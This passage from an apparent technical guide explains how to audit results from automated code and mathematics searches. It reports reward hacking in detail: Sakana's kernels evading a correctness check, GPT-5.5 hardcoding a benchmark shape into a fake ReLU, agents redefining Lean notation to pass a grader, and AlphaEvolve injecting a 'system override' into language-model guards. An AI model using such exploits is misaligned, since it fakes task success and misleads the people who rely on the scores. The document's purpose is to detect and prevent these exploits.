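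Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (quoted in Import AI, 2025), but the typical result in the paper was much smaller. The best program was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, and the median speed-up on those 186 was 1.52 times. Across all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34 times. The largest speed-ups came from a few tasks, where an exploit is most likely.

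The company also released the programs, about 30,000 in all, including 17,481 that its evaluator had marked as correct. Outsiders could then run them, and the Twitter user @main_horse tested some and helped show that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

By 24 February, Sakana AI had admitted this in a statement. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying the exploit worked "in a number of cases". The revised paper uses the phrase "in a small percentage of cases". Neither phrase gives a count, so we can't tell from them how much of the original result was false. Lange and colleagues wrote that they had since made the evaluator more robust, and thanked the user who had tested their programs.

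Qi and colleagues also depended on other researchers publishing their repairs and test scripts. They excluded PAR, a prominent repair system, from their study because they couldn't obtain its repairs despite repeated requests.

Anyone who uses the Sakana archive now has to screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compared its own results with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, a language model reviewed the code of the programs that the archive listed as correct, starting with the fastest and continuing until one passed or none remained. The same procedure works for any search that keeps its runners-up.

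### A stricter benchmark

Later in 2025 the Sakana team published a new benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks they considered faulty.

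More than 80 of the 200 tasks had at least one of several faults. In some, every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would never be wrong by more than 0.01. In others, the output hardly changed when the input did. The most common reason for removing a task was that a language model judged that the PyTorch reference program did unnecessary work.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore a poor measure of cheating. One removed task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary one. If the diagonal has *N* numbers and the other matrix has *M* columns, the slow way takes *N*²*M* multiplications, almost all of them by zero. The evolved program multiplies each row by one number, which takes *NM* multiplications. It is a sensible program, and it ran 51 times as fast as the reference. Diagonal multiplication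 was also one of the original paper's examples of a speed-up of at least 50 times. New inputs would not have exposed a mistake in the calculation, because the slow reference inflated the speed-up.

The new benchmark's evaluator can run each program from several starting states and on several input sizes. The benchmark also covers the calculations for both training and using a neural network. Lange and colleagues evolved programs for one input size and then timed them on others. Programs for two simple operations lost speed on the new sizes, which suggests that the search had tuned them to the original size, but a program for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept its speed advantage.

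Tuning a program to one array size is ordinary engineering, not an exploit, if the program will always run on arrays of that size. But if users will run it on arrays of any size, its speed on that one size is misleading even when every output is correct. The auditor should therefore measure speed as well as correctness on the new inputs.

The system also has language models screen new programs before they run, looking for code that won't compile, uses memory wrongly or calculates the wrong numbers. On balanced sets of 30 programs, the screeners were right about these faults 82%, 80% and 73% of the time respectively, where guessing would give 50%. For the operations used in running a network, screening raised the share of working programs among those the evaluator ran from 55–70% to 80–85%, which saved processor time. But screening can't replace a test on new inputs, because it was wrong about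 the numbers in about a quarter of cases.

### KernelBench-Verified

KernelBench's standard correctness test draws its inputs at random from between 0 and 1, so a program never has to deal with a negative number. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, added hidden tests that change the values. They multiply the ordinary inputs by four factors, and a program has to pass all four versions:

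- 1, which repeats the ordinary test;
- 3, to expose errors with larger numbers;
- 0.01, to expose errors close to zero;
- −1, to expose programs that work only for positive numbers.

One task is to apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the benchmark, and if so returned the input unchanged. This is the right answer for positive numbers, and the program appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, but it failed on negative inputs.

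For any other size, the program actually calculated ReLU, so testing it only on new sizes would have made it look correct. The auditor also has to try new values at the original size. Even without a reference to compare against, the auditor could expose this program by checking that ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x*, which is true for every number, because returning the input unchanged gives 2*x*.

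Zhang and colleagues deliberately do not change the sizes, because they regard tuning to a known size as legitimate. GPU programs often run faster when the compiler knows how many times a loop will repeat. This is reasonable for their benchmark, but an engineer who needs a program that works for all sizes would need to add the size tests from robust-kbench.

#### How much of the fall the hidden tests explain

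GPT-5.5's programs were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original evaluation, but only 0.88 times as fast under the new one. Most of this fall came from a change to the baseline, not from wrong outputs. Zhang and colleagues had turned on a PyTorch setting that uses the processor's special matrix hardware, at slightly lower precision. People who use these processors commonly have it on. With the setting off, a program could look fast just because it used that hardware and PyTorch didn't.

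The hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average more on the simplest tasks, which consist of one operation each, than on tasks that chain several operations. On the single-operation tasks, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On the chained tasks, the baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the hidden tests account for a little over a third of the fall on the single-operation tasks and about 5% on the chained tasks.

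Across the whole benchmark, the new baseline alone affected 21.2% of tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. A task counts as affected if any of the seven models tested had a program that failed the hidden tests or lost at least half its speed-up under the new baseline. The share for a single model would be smaller.

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of one huge result. Suppose 100 programs all run exactly as fast as PyTorch, and an exploit then makes one of them look 374 times as fast. The geometric mean speedup rises from 1 to only about 1.06 (the 100th root of 374), while an ordinary average would rise to 4.73. An auditor should find out which kind of average is reported, and look at the largest individual results in either case.

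Despite the fall below 1, GPT-5.5 wrote fast programs in a separate comparison with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the matrix hardware by default. With the hidden tests still in place, it averaged a speed-up of 1.63 on the tasks that chain operations. The gains came from combining several operations into one program, which reduces reads and writes to memory.

In KernelBench-Verified, each model wrote five separate programs for each task without seeing earlier results, and the evaluator kept the fastest correct one. This is selection by score, though not evolution, and five attempts were enough to produce the false ReLU program. An evolutionary search would probably run into more exploits, but we can't estimate how many from these figures.

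#### Failures that aren't exploits

Some programs failed the new inputs because of ordinary mistakes. One calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This works in theory, but a computer rounds both numbers, and if they are almost equal, their difference is mostly rounding error. The program passed on the original inputs but was wrong by up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. It is unfit for use as written, but an engineer could repair it by changing one formula, whereas the false ReLU program contains no calculation to repair at that size.

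Correct programs can also fail if the test allows too little rounding error, since adding a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's pass rate on the simplest tasks dropped from 99% to 83%. The average speed-up of its passing programs rose from 0.90 to 1.25, even though no program had improved, because many of those that now failed were slow ones that added long lists of numbers. An auditor can choose a fair limit by running a trusted program with its additions in several orders and measuring how much the results vary.

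### What new inputs miss

#### Faults outside the chosen inputs

KernelBench-Verified's hidden tests accepted some wrong programs, which language models found by reading the code. One task compares a large square table of predictions with a list of targets, each either 1 or −1, and returns the average error. The correct program matches each target with a column. A program by Kimi K2.6 matched each target with a row, yet passed on all four versions of the inputs. The table had more than a billion random entries, so its rows and columns were similar on average, and the mistake barely changed the result. Multiplying everything by 3 or −1 doesn't change that.

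A patterned input would have caught the fault. Suppose the top half of the table is all ones and the bottom half all zeros, while the first half of the targets are 1 and the rest are −1. The error for a prediction *p* and target *t* is 1 − *pt*, or zero if that is negative. The correct average error is 1, but the faulty program returns 0.5. Random inputs are good at finding faults that affect many values, but they can hide a mix-up between positions, so it makes sense to include a few patterned cases whose answers a person can work out.

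Another program, by GPT-5.5, calculated running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. The product of many numbers between 0 and 1 soon becomes too small for the computer to store and turns into zero. The program stopped at that point and left the rest of the row as zeros, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues count this as an exploit, although the outputs are correct for any finite numbers, because zero multiplied by a finite number is still zero. The speed, however, depends on the test inputs. If the numbers were all close to 1, the product would not reach zero and the program would have to work through the whole row. The hidden tests couldn't detect this because they checked only correctness on the new values and measured speed on the original ones. Timing the program on numbers close to 1 would show how much of its speed advantage remains.

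#### A wrong reference or a faulty task

Differential testing assumes that the reference is right. If the reference and the evolved program share a mistake, their outputs will match on the inputs it affects, and the test will miss it. This can easily happen when the search starts from the reference code, or when the same language model wrote both programs. A second reference helps if someone else writes it from the task description and not from the first reference.

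Stored answers can also be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often models cheat on programming problems, contained nine problems whose test cases broke the problem's own rules. In some, the description required positive whole numbers but the expected answer included a zero. In others, the description allowed many answers but the test accepted only an arbitrary one. A program that follows the description then fails, and often the only way to pass is to copy the expected answer into the code or change the tests. Models cheated much more often on these problems. In an evolutionary search, a single such case would favour programs that cheat over programs that follow the description.

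In other tasks, the reference is correct but the right answer never changes, as in the KernelBench task whose answer is always zero. Zhang and colleagues removed three such tasks, on which GPT-5.5 had simply returned zeros and achieved apparent speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Lange and colleagues found a similar task that ends by applying softmax, a function that rescales a set of numbers to add up to 1, to a single number. The result is always 1, so their search returned a program that skipped the preceding calculation and appeared to be 123 times as fast as PyTorch. Testing outputs cannot detect these exploits, because the programs give the right answer on every input.

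This kind of fault is easier to find by testing the reference program. Zhang and colleagues ran every reference program with three different random seeds on each of the four versions of the inputs, and looked for outputs that stayed the same in every run. Using only the original inputs would have wrongly flagged several other tasks. An engineer can run a check like this before the search starts.

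#### A correct answer from the wrong place

New inputs also can't show where a program got its answer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit on KernelBench in which the program does no calculation. The evaluator runs the reference program first, and the correct answer stays in the processor's memory. The candidate then returns an output array that occupies the same memory, without writing anything to it. The evaluator reads the reference's answer from that array and marks the candidate correct.

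Changing the inputs doesn't expose a program that copies the reference's answer from memory, because the reference calculates a new correct answer each time and leaves it in the same place. Lange and colleagues reported checking their best programs on a range of inputs, but such a check could pass every program with this exploit. Running the candidate before the reference, or filling the memory with meaningless numbers before the candidate runs, would expose it. Testing outputs would also miss programs that calculate the right answer but interfere with the clock, as some of those rejected in *SOL-ExecBench* did.

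An answer can also come from outside the program. The AI company Poolside was training a model when its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the jump to the task files, which still contained the project's version history. That history can include the developers' own repair. A copied repair is correct, so it should pass tests on new inputs too. The team became suspicious because the model hadn't improved on other benchmarks. For an evolutionary search, the equivalent check is to rerun the whole search on a new task whose answer it can't look up.

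## Checking numerical and mathematical results exactly

Tests on new inputs find only the faults that those inputs trigger. Some results allow a stronger check, because the claim about them is a precise mathematical statement. For example, if a search arranges 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, an auditor may be able to prove that every sphere touches the central one and that none overlap. Such a proof holds regardless of how the search found the arrangement or whether its scoring code had faults.

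During the search, though, the evaluator usually works with approximations to save time, and a search can exploit the difference between the approximate value and the true one. Many documented cases come from AlphaEvolve, which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited the way a problem was set up instead of solving it, but doesn't give the number of problems affected.

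### Rounding and tolerances

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Around 10¹⁶, the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶, and two points one unit apart can get the same coordinates. This rounding can hide a gap or an overlap in a design whose parts are that far from the origin.

Rounding also matters when a formula divides one tiny number by another. One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. Two of them touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart, and the usual formula for that distance divides by the sine of the angle between the axes. When the axes are nearly parallel, both numbers in the division are tiny, and rounding error can dominate the answer. To prevent AlphaEvolve from exploiting this, the mathematicians required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide, because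 nearly parallel cylinders usually touch far outside it.

An evaluator can't test rounded numbers for exact equality, so it accepts numbers that differ by less than some tolerance. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. According to Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), the first evaluator for this problem accepted distances that agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly exploited the tolerance by putting many of the vertices in almost the same place. If four vertices lie within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other, their distances to any fifth vertex differ by at most 10⁻¹⁰. A tighter tolerance would only have led the search to move them closer together.

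The repaired evaluator scales each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the mismatch between the distances by the square of the shortest side. If moving vertices ten times closer together reduces the mismatch tenfold, dividing by a square that is a hundred times smaller makes the polygon's score ten times worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex had four.

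A simpler repair is to reject nearly degenerate designs. In a problem about points in the plane, the evaluator rejected any set in which two points were too close together or three points formed too small a triangle. This check removes the cases where rounding matters most, but it also rules out any valid design that needs close points.

### Conditions tested only at sample points

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000π*x*) equals 1 at every one of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the test although it is negative on half the interval. More precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the values at the tested points are exactly 1.

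A limit on the function's slope can close the gap. If the slope never exceeds *L* in either direction and the grid spacing is *h*, every point is within *h*/2 of a grid point, and the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 on the way there. The function is therefore never negative if

value at every grid point ≥ *Lh*/2.

With *L* = 10 and *h* = 0.001, the required margin is 0.005. A smaller margin isn't enough, because a function that equals 0.004 at two neighbouring grid points could fall to −0.001 between them.

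*L* has to come from a proof or from a restriction on the designs. Estimating it from the sampled values would give a slope of zero for the cosine, because those values are all 1. The cosine's true maximum slope is 2000π, or about 6,283. This requires a margin of 3.14, so the cosine correctly fails the check.

This test also produces false alarms. The function (*x* − 0.5)² is never negative, but it fails however fine the grid is because it equals zero at a grid point. An auditor can accept it by algebra instead, since it is a square.

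#### Estimated integrals

The first problem the mathematicians tried concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For a function *f* whose integral is 1, the overlap at shift *t* is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*), and the aim is to maximise the smallest overlap for shifts between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that this smallest overlap can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually suggested a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

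The mathematicians write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width, a restriction that worked well on several related problems. This restriction makes an exact check possible. The integral of such a function is the step width times the sum of the step heights. The overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the width, so its smallest value must occur at one of those shifts or at an end of the range, and a finite number of calculations covers every shift.

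#### Straight lines between correct points

Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a very large network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one's share of links against its share of triangles, joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores to smaller areas underneath.

The points were correct, but the straight lines joining them ran below the true minimum. A network with half of the possible links need not contain any triangles. With two thirds of the links, at least 2/9 of all groups of three nodes must form triangles. Halfway between these two points, the line gives a share of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its networks to make the area under the lines as small as possible, and that area came out smaller than the proven minimum.

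The fix again relies on a limit on the slope. Removing links never adds triangles, and the minimum share of triangles can rise at most three times as fast as the share of links. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line leftward from each point and a line of slope 3 rightward, and scored the area below all of these lines. In the example, this gives 0.222 at the midpoint. That value is too high, but it can't be exploited, and adding more networks lowers it. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

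The false score was easy to recognise because the true minimum was already known. An expected limit is a less useful check if nobody has proved it. In a problem about an inequality for polynomials, the mathematicians thought they knew the full region of constants for which it held, but AlphaEvolve couldn't find polynomials to rule out some pairs of constants just outside it. Their region was too small because they had overlooked the effect of requiring the polynomial's roots to sum to zero. AlphaEvolve's result led to two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

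### A language model in place of an exact rule

An evaluator can also approximate a logical rule by asking a language model to follow it. In one experiment, mathematicians evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but the best programs phrased their questions so that it repeated the formula in its reply. The mathematicians then limited its replies to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but many answers were still wrong.

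A second experiment used a puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two questions. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood them. AlphaEvolve reworded the questions, then began to manipulate the guards. The final program announced a system override that required the guard to tell the truth, and it earned $110 every time.

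This evaluator gave a mediocre score to a correct strategy and a perfect score to an exploit. Ordinary code could have calculated each guard's answer without error, but only if the questions had been written in a fixed logical format instead of plain English.

### Repeating the approximate calculation

The easiest audit is to repeat the approximate calculation more carefully. One problem was to find how small the largest value on the unit circle can be for polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1. The evaluator tested each polynomial at evenly spaced points around the circle. After the run, the mathematicians retested the results at more points to see whether the scores held.

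With a limit on the slope, this second test would give a guaranteed bound on the true maximum. For a polynomial of degree 100, divided by √101 as in the study, the size changes by at most about 503 per radian. If 158,000 points are sampled about 0.00004 radians apart, the true maximum can't exceed the largest sampled value by more than 0.01. A computer can evaluate that many points in seconds, so the check is practical for a finished design even if it is too slow to run on every candidate.

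A second method of calculation can expose faults that a finer version of the first would repeat. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange thin triangles so that together they covered as little area as possible. The evaluator used a geometry library, and the mathematicians also estimated the areas by testing many points, either random or on a regular grid. If the triangles cover a fifth of a unit square, a million random points give a standard error of 0.0004. That would reveal an error of 0.01 in the library's calculation, but not one of 0.0001. The comparison would also miss an error in the triangles' coordinates if both methods used them.

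### From higher precision to formal proof

The following checks give stronger guarantees and generally take more work as the table goes down.

| Check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher precision | Much smaller rounding errors | Faults between sample points, and any remaining rounding error |
| Rational arithmetic | No rounding errors | Faults between sample points |
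| Interval arithmetic | A range certain to contain the true value | A wrong formula |
| Certificate | Data that let a simple program confirm the claim | A mistake in the argument that links the data to the claim |
| Proof checked in Lean | A machine check of every logical step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

One check is to repeat the calculation at higher precision, with, say, 50 digits instead of 16. If the result changes noticeably, rounding had affected it. If it doesn't, rounding probably wasn't the problem, but this isn't proof.

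**Rational arithmetic** stores numbers as fractions, which makes addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison exact, but the fractions can grow very long. For a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, the mathematicians wrote two evaluators: a fast but "leaky" one that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. Each estimated the last point at which the function changed sign. An earlier point gave a better score, so an evaluator that missed a late sign change would have made a design look better than it was. The paper gives no figures for how often the two disagreed.

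An engineer can run the fast evaluator on every candidate and the slow one on each new leader before it becomes a parent. If the slow evaluator runs only at the end, candidates that exploit the fast one could already have taken over the population. Short trial runs also help to find exploitable faults. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, calls these runs essential for closing loopholes in the scoring.

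Fractions can't represent numbers such as √2 exactly, so using them may exclude some designs. In a problem about how many times a set of points and a set of lines can meet, mathematicians allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. The evaluator could then check exactly whether a point lay on a line. But some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid, so the search couldn't find them.

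**Interval arithmetic** replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and rounds the ends of the range outwards after every step. For example, it can represent √2 as the range from 1.4142 to 1.4143. If the calculated gap between two parts lies between 0.0003 and 0.0005, the parts don't overlap. If it lies between −0.0001 and 0.0002, they may overlap, and the auditor needs a more precise calculation.

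The method can also cover a whole region at once, without sample points. For *x* between 0 and 1, both *x* and 1 − *x* lie between 0 and 1, so *x*(1 − *x*) + 0.1 lies between 0.1 and 1.1 and is positive throughout. But the ranges can become too wide. Subtracting *x* from itself gives a range from −1 to 1, because the method treats the two copies as independent. Dividing the region into smaller pieces narrows the ranges.

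The mathematicians used a similar worst-case approach for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. The evaluator divided the space into small cells, moved the sofa in very small steps, and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Testing only the listed positions could have missed a part of the sofa that cut through a wall between one position and the next. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, this method showed that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and the mathematicians estimate the true volume at 1.84. The lower bound of 1.81 exceeds their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

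#### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. In the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve raised the number of spheres known to fit in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Its evaluator added up the overlaps, but rounding meant the total was tiny and not always zero. The mathematicians found that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ proves that an exact arrangement exists.

One way to prove this is to scale up the spheres' coordinates, measured from the centre, and round them to whole numbers. A program then checks that the distance between any two points is at least as large as the greatest distance from any point to the centre. It compares squared distances, which are whole numbers, so the comparison is exact. In the triangle formed by the centre and any two points, the side opposite the centre is at least as long as either of the other two, so the angle at the centre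 is at least 60 degrees. Equal spheres placed in those directions, all touching the central one, therefore can't overlap. The whole-number coordinates are a certificate that anyone can check with a few lines of code.

This test works only if the arrangement has some slack. Six coins fit around a seventh with each touching its neighbours, but this valid arrangement needs a different proof because its angles are exactly 60 degrees, which whole-number coordinates cannot reproduce.

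Some claims require an equation to hold exactly, so an auditor has to show that a true solution lies near the approximate one. This can be easy for a single equation. For example, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is greater, so some number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square of exactly 2. Problems with many unknowns need a more elaborate version of this argument. AlphaEvolve took two hours to find seven cylinders whose axes were within roughly 3 × 10⁻¹² of the required distance. An earlier team's proof that seven cylinders can meet this requirement exactly took about four months of processor time for one arrangement and one month for another.

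The mathematicians did not take this step for spherical designs. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere for which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The mathematicians accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some improved on published results. But the definition requires an error of zero, so these sets are only candidates. The paper suggests certifying them with Arb, a software library for interval arithmetic.

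### A complete chain and where it stopped

In the study's work on the finite-field Kakeya problem, an evolved construction led to a formal proof. The problem uses a space whose coordinates are the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime and arithmetic wraps round after *p* − 1. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

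AlphaEvolve evolved programs that built such sets for any suitable prime, and scored each program on its average over many primes. In three dimensions, one construction works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points are enough. For *p* = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points in the space, and counting the points in the set gives 53 too. The result slightly refined the best earlier one, which had the same first two terms.

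A program can check any one prime exactly, but the claim covers infinitely many. The mathematicians gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. Agreement at four primes would have confirmed the formula if they had already known that the size was a cubic polynomial in *p*, but the proof had to show this too. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step.

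In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with about *p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16 points, plus an error term that grows like *p*^1.5. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time. Comparing the formula with the construction's actual sizes couldn't confirm it either, because the formula wasn't exact. For *p* = 101, *p*^1.5 is about 1,015, so a disagreement of a thousand points could be part of the error term. The mathematicians checked the proof by hand, and did the same for a construction in five dimensions. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* also treats certification by a human expert as the alternative when a computer can't confirm a result.

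### What exact checking leaves open

A formal proof establishes the statement the computer checked, which may not be the one the engineer meant. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 language-model agents worked on 71 formally stated mathematical problems. They solved 37 correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found that it could pass the automatic grader by overriding the notation, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted invalid solutions to the other 34.

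Redefining notation can make a hard statement trivial to prove without changing how it looks. If a file redefines the symbol for "less than" so that it holds between any two numbers, every inequality that uses it becomes easy to prove. The AlphaEvolve candidate that gave a list its own meaning of "length" used the same trick. To prevent this, the evaluator can take the statement and all its definitions from a file that the candidate can't change, and accept only the proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* calls the study a case study rather than a benchmark, so it doesn't show how often such exploits occur. The study also didn't use evolutionary search.

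A result can also be correct but narrower than the claim based on it. One problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every *n*, but scored it only on values of *n* that were perfect squares. Its program was optimal for those values and inconsistent for others. In another problem, AlphaEvolve built sets of about 30,000 numbers with slightly fewer sums and products than the best known general formula would suggest. The counts were right, but the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear for larger ones.

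A proof doesn't show that a result is new. Tao writes that the four-dimensional Kakeya construction at first seemed to be a more noticeable improvement, until the mathematicians found essentially the same construction in an earlier paper by Bukh and Chao. The only remaining improvement was a more precise calculation of the error.

Most engineering goals cannot be stated exactly enough to prove. An engineer can prove that a sorting program returns the right list for every input, or that a program managing a language model's memory never exceeds its budget. But nobody can write a formula for which entries the model will need in its next conversation, or for what counts as walking well on an ordinary floor. For a simulated robot, a proof applies only to the simulator's equations and the score the engineer chose. Solving the equations for Sims's creatures exactly would confirm that the tall ones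 reach a high average speed by falling over.

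## Examining how a design gets its score

An auditor can find out what a design does to earn its score, even though nobody can prove that a robot walks well or that a circuit will still work in another room. If the score depends on something present only in the evaluator or the laboratory, the design will probably fail elsewhere. Examining a design this way is slower than running more tests, because the auditor has to form a theory of how it works and then try to disprove it.

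### Watching the behaviour

Watching a design move takes the least effort, and it exposed Krcah's toppling "jumpers" within seconds. The auditor can find when the score rises and check what the design is doing then. Sims's tall creatures covered almost all their distance while falling and then lay still, which a walking creature would not do.

The makers of the video game NERO, in which players train robot soldiers, found an exploit in the same way. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb over the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. A score for reaching the other side would be the same for both routes.

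Watching a design's behaviour can also reveal a fault that makes the task harder. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After they changed the simulator, the search took five times as long. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. The change had disabled the main motor, and the search had found a way to reach the target without it.

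Strange movement isn't proof of an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of them got there by spinning in lopsided circles. Spinning worked better than the textbook solution at high speed. It also coped better with differences between individual robots, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often.

### Removing what the design should need

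An exploit can look just like the intended behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that Kai Olav Ellefsen's team evolved to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were safe to eat. The team changed the poisonous objects in every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answers in. The best networks ate the food and avoided the poison, but they did so by ignoring most of what they sensed and relying on the strict alternation of food and poison.

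Two simple tests would expose these networks. If the auditor hides the objects' appearance, a network that recognises poison should do no better than chance, whereas these networks would score as well as before. If the auditor presents equal amounts of food and poison in random order, a network that always reverses its previous answer would be right only half the time. Ellefsen's team solved the problem by randomising the order.

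For most designs, removing something the task requires should lower the score, and removing something it doesn't require should leave the score unchanged. A different result in either case points to an exploit or to a misunderstanding of what the task requires.

How the auditor removes an input affects what a drop in score means. Setting a camera's image to black may disrupt a working controller that has never encountered darkness, so a large drop wouldn't show that the controller normally uses what it sees. Swapping in images from other trials is a fairer test, because the images are still ordinary and the only change is that they no longer match the current situation.

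Ablation means removing or disabling a part of the design to see whether its score depends on that part. A robot with two sensors that do the same job may score just as well when either one is disabled, so the auditor should also disable both together. The rest of the design must stay the same. Running the search again with the part disabled can show what is possible without it, but not whether the original design used it. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and ran the search again, expecting the arm only to push a box around. The search found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left it holding the box.

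### Thompson's circuit

The best-known ablation of an evolved design gave a result that its designer couldn't fully explain. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with small logic cells that software can configure and connect. The search could use a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

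The circuit had no clock and no external components for measuring time. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. To score each candidate, the evaluator loaded it onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and compared the average output voltage for the two frequencies.

At first, a plain wire from input to output could score above zero, because the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson corrected for the difference, which was about 0.7%. After 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, the output was a steady 0 volts for one tone and a steady 5 volts for the other.

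#### The cells that seemed unconnected

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells. A program then picked a cell at random and clamped it, fixing its output at 0 or 1. If the score stayed the same, the program kept the clamp and tried another cell. This eventually left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged performance, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

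The procedure had a weakness that affects any step-by-step ablation. Some cells mattered so little that the program couldn't detect the loss from clamping one, but clamping them all had a noticeable effect. Suppose each clamp lowers the score by 0.1% and the program can detect only drops of 0.5% or more. Twenty clamps could then lower the score by 2% without the program detecting a drop at any step. Comparing each version with the original design, instead of with the previous version, would catch the loss after about five clamps. Thompson handled the problem by watching the output for several minutes after each doubtful clamp.

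#### Temperature and position

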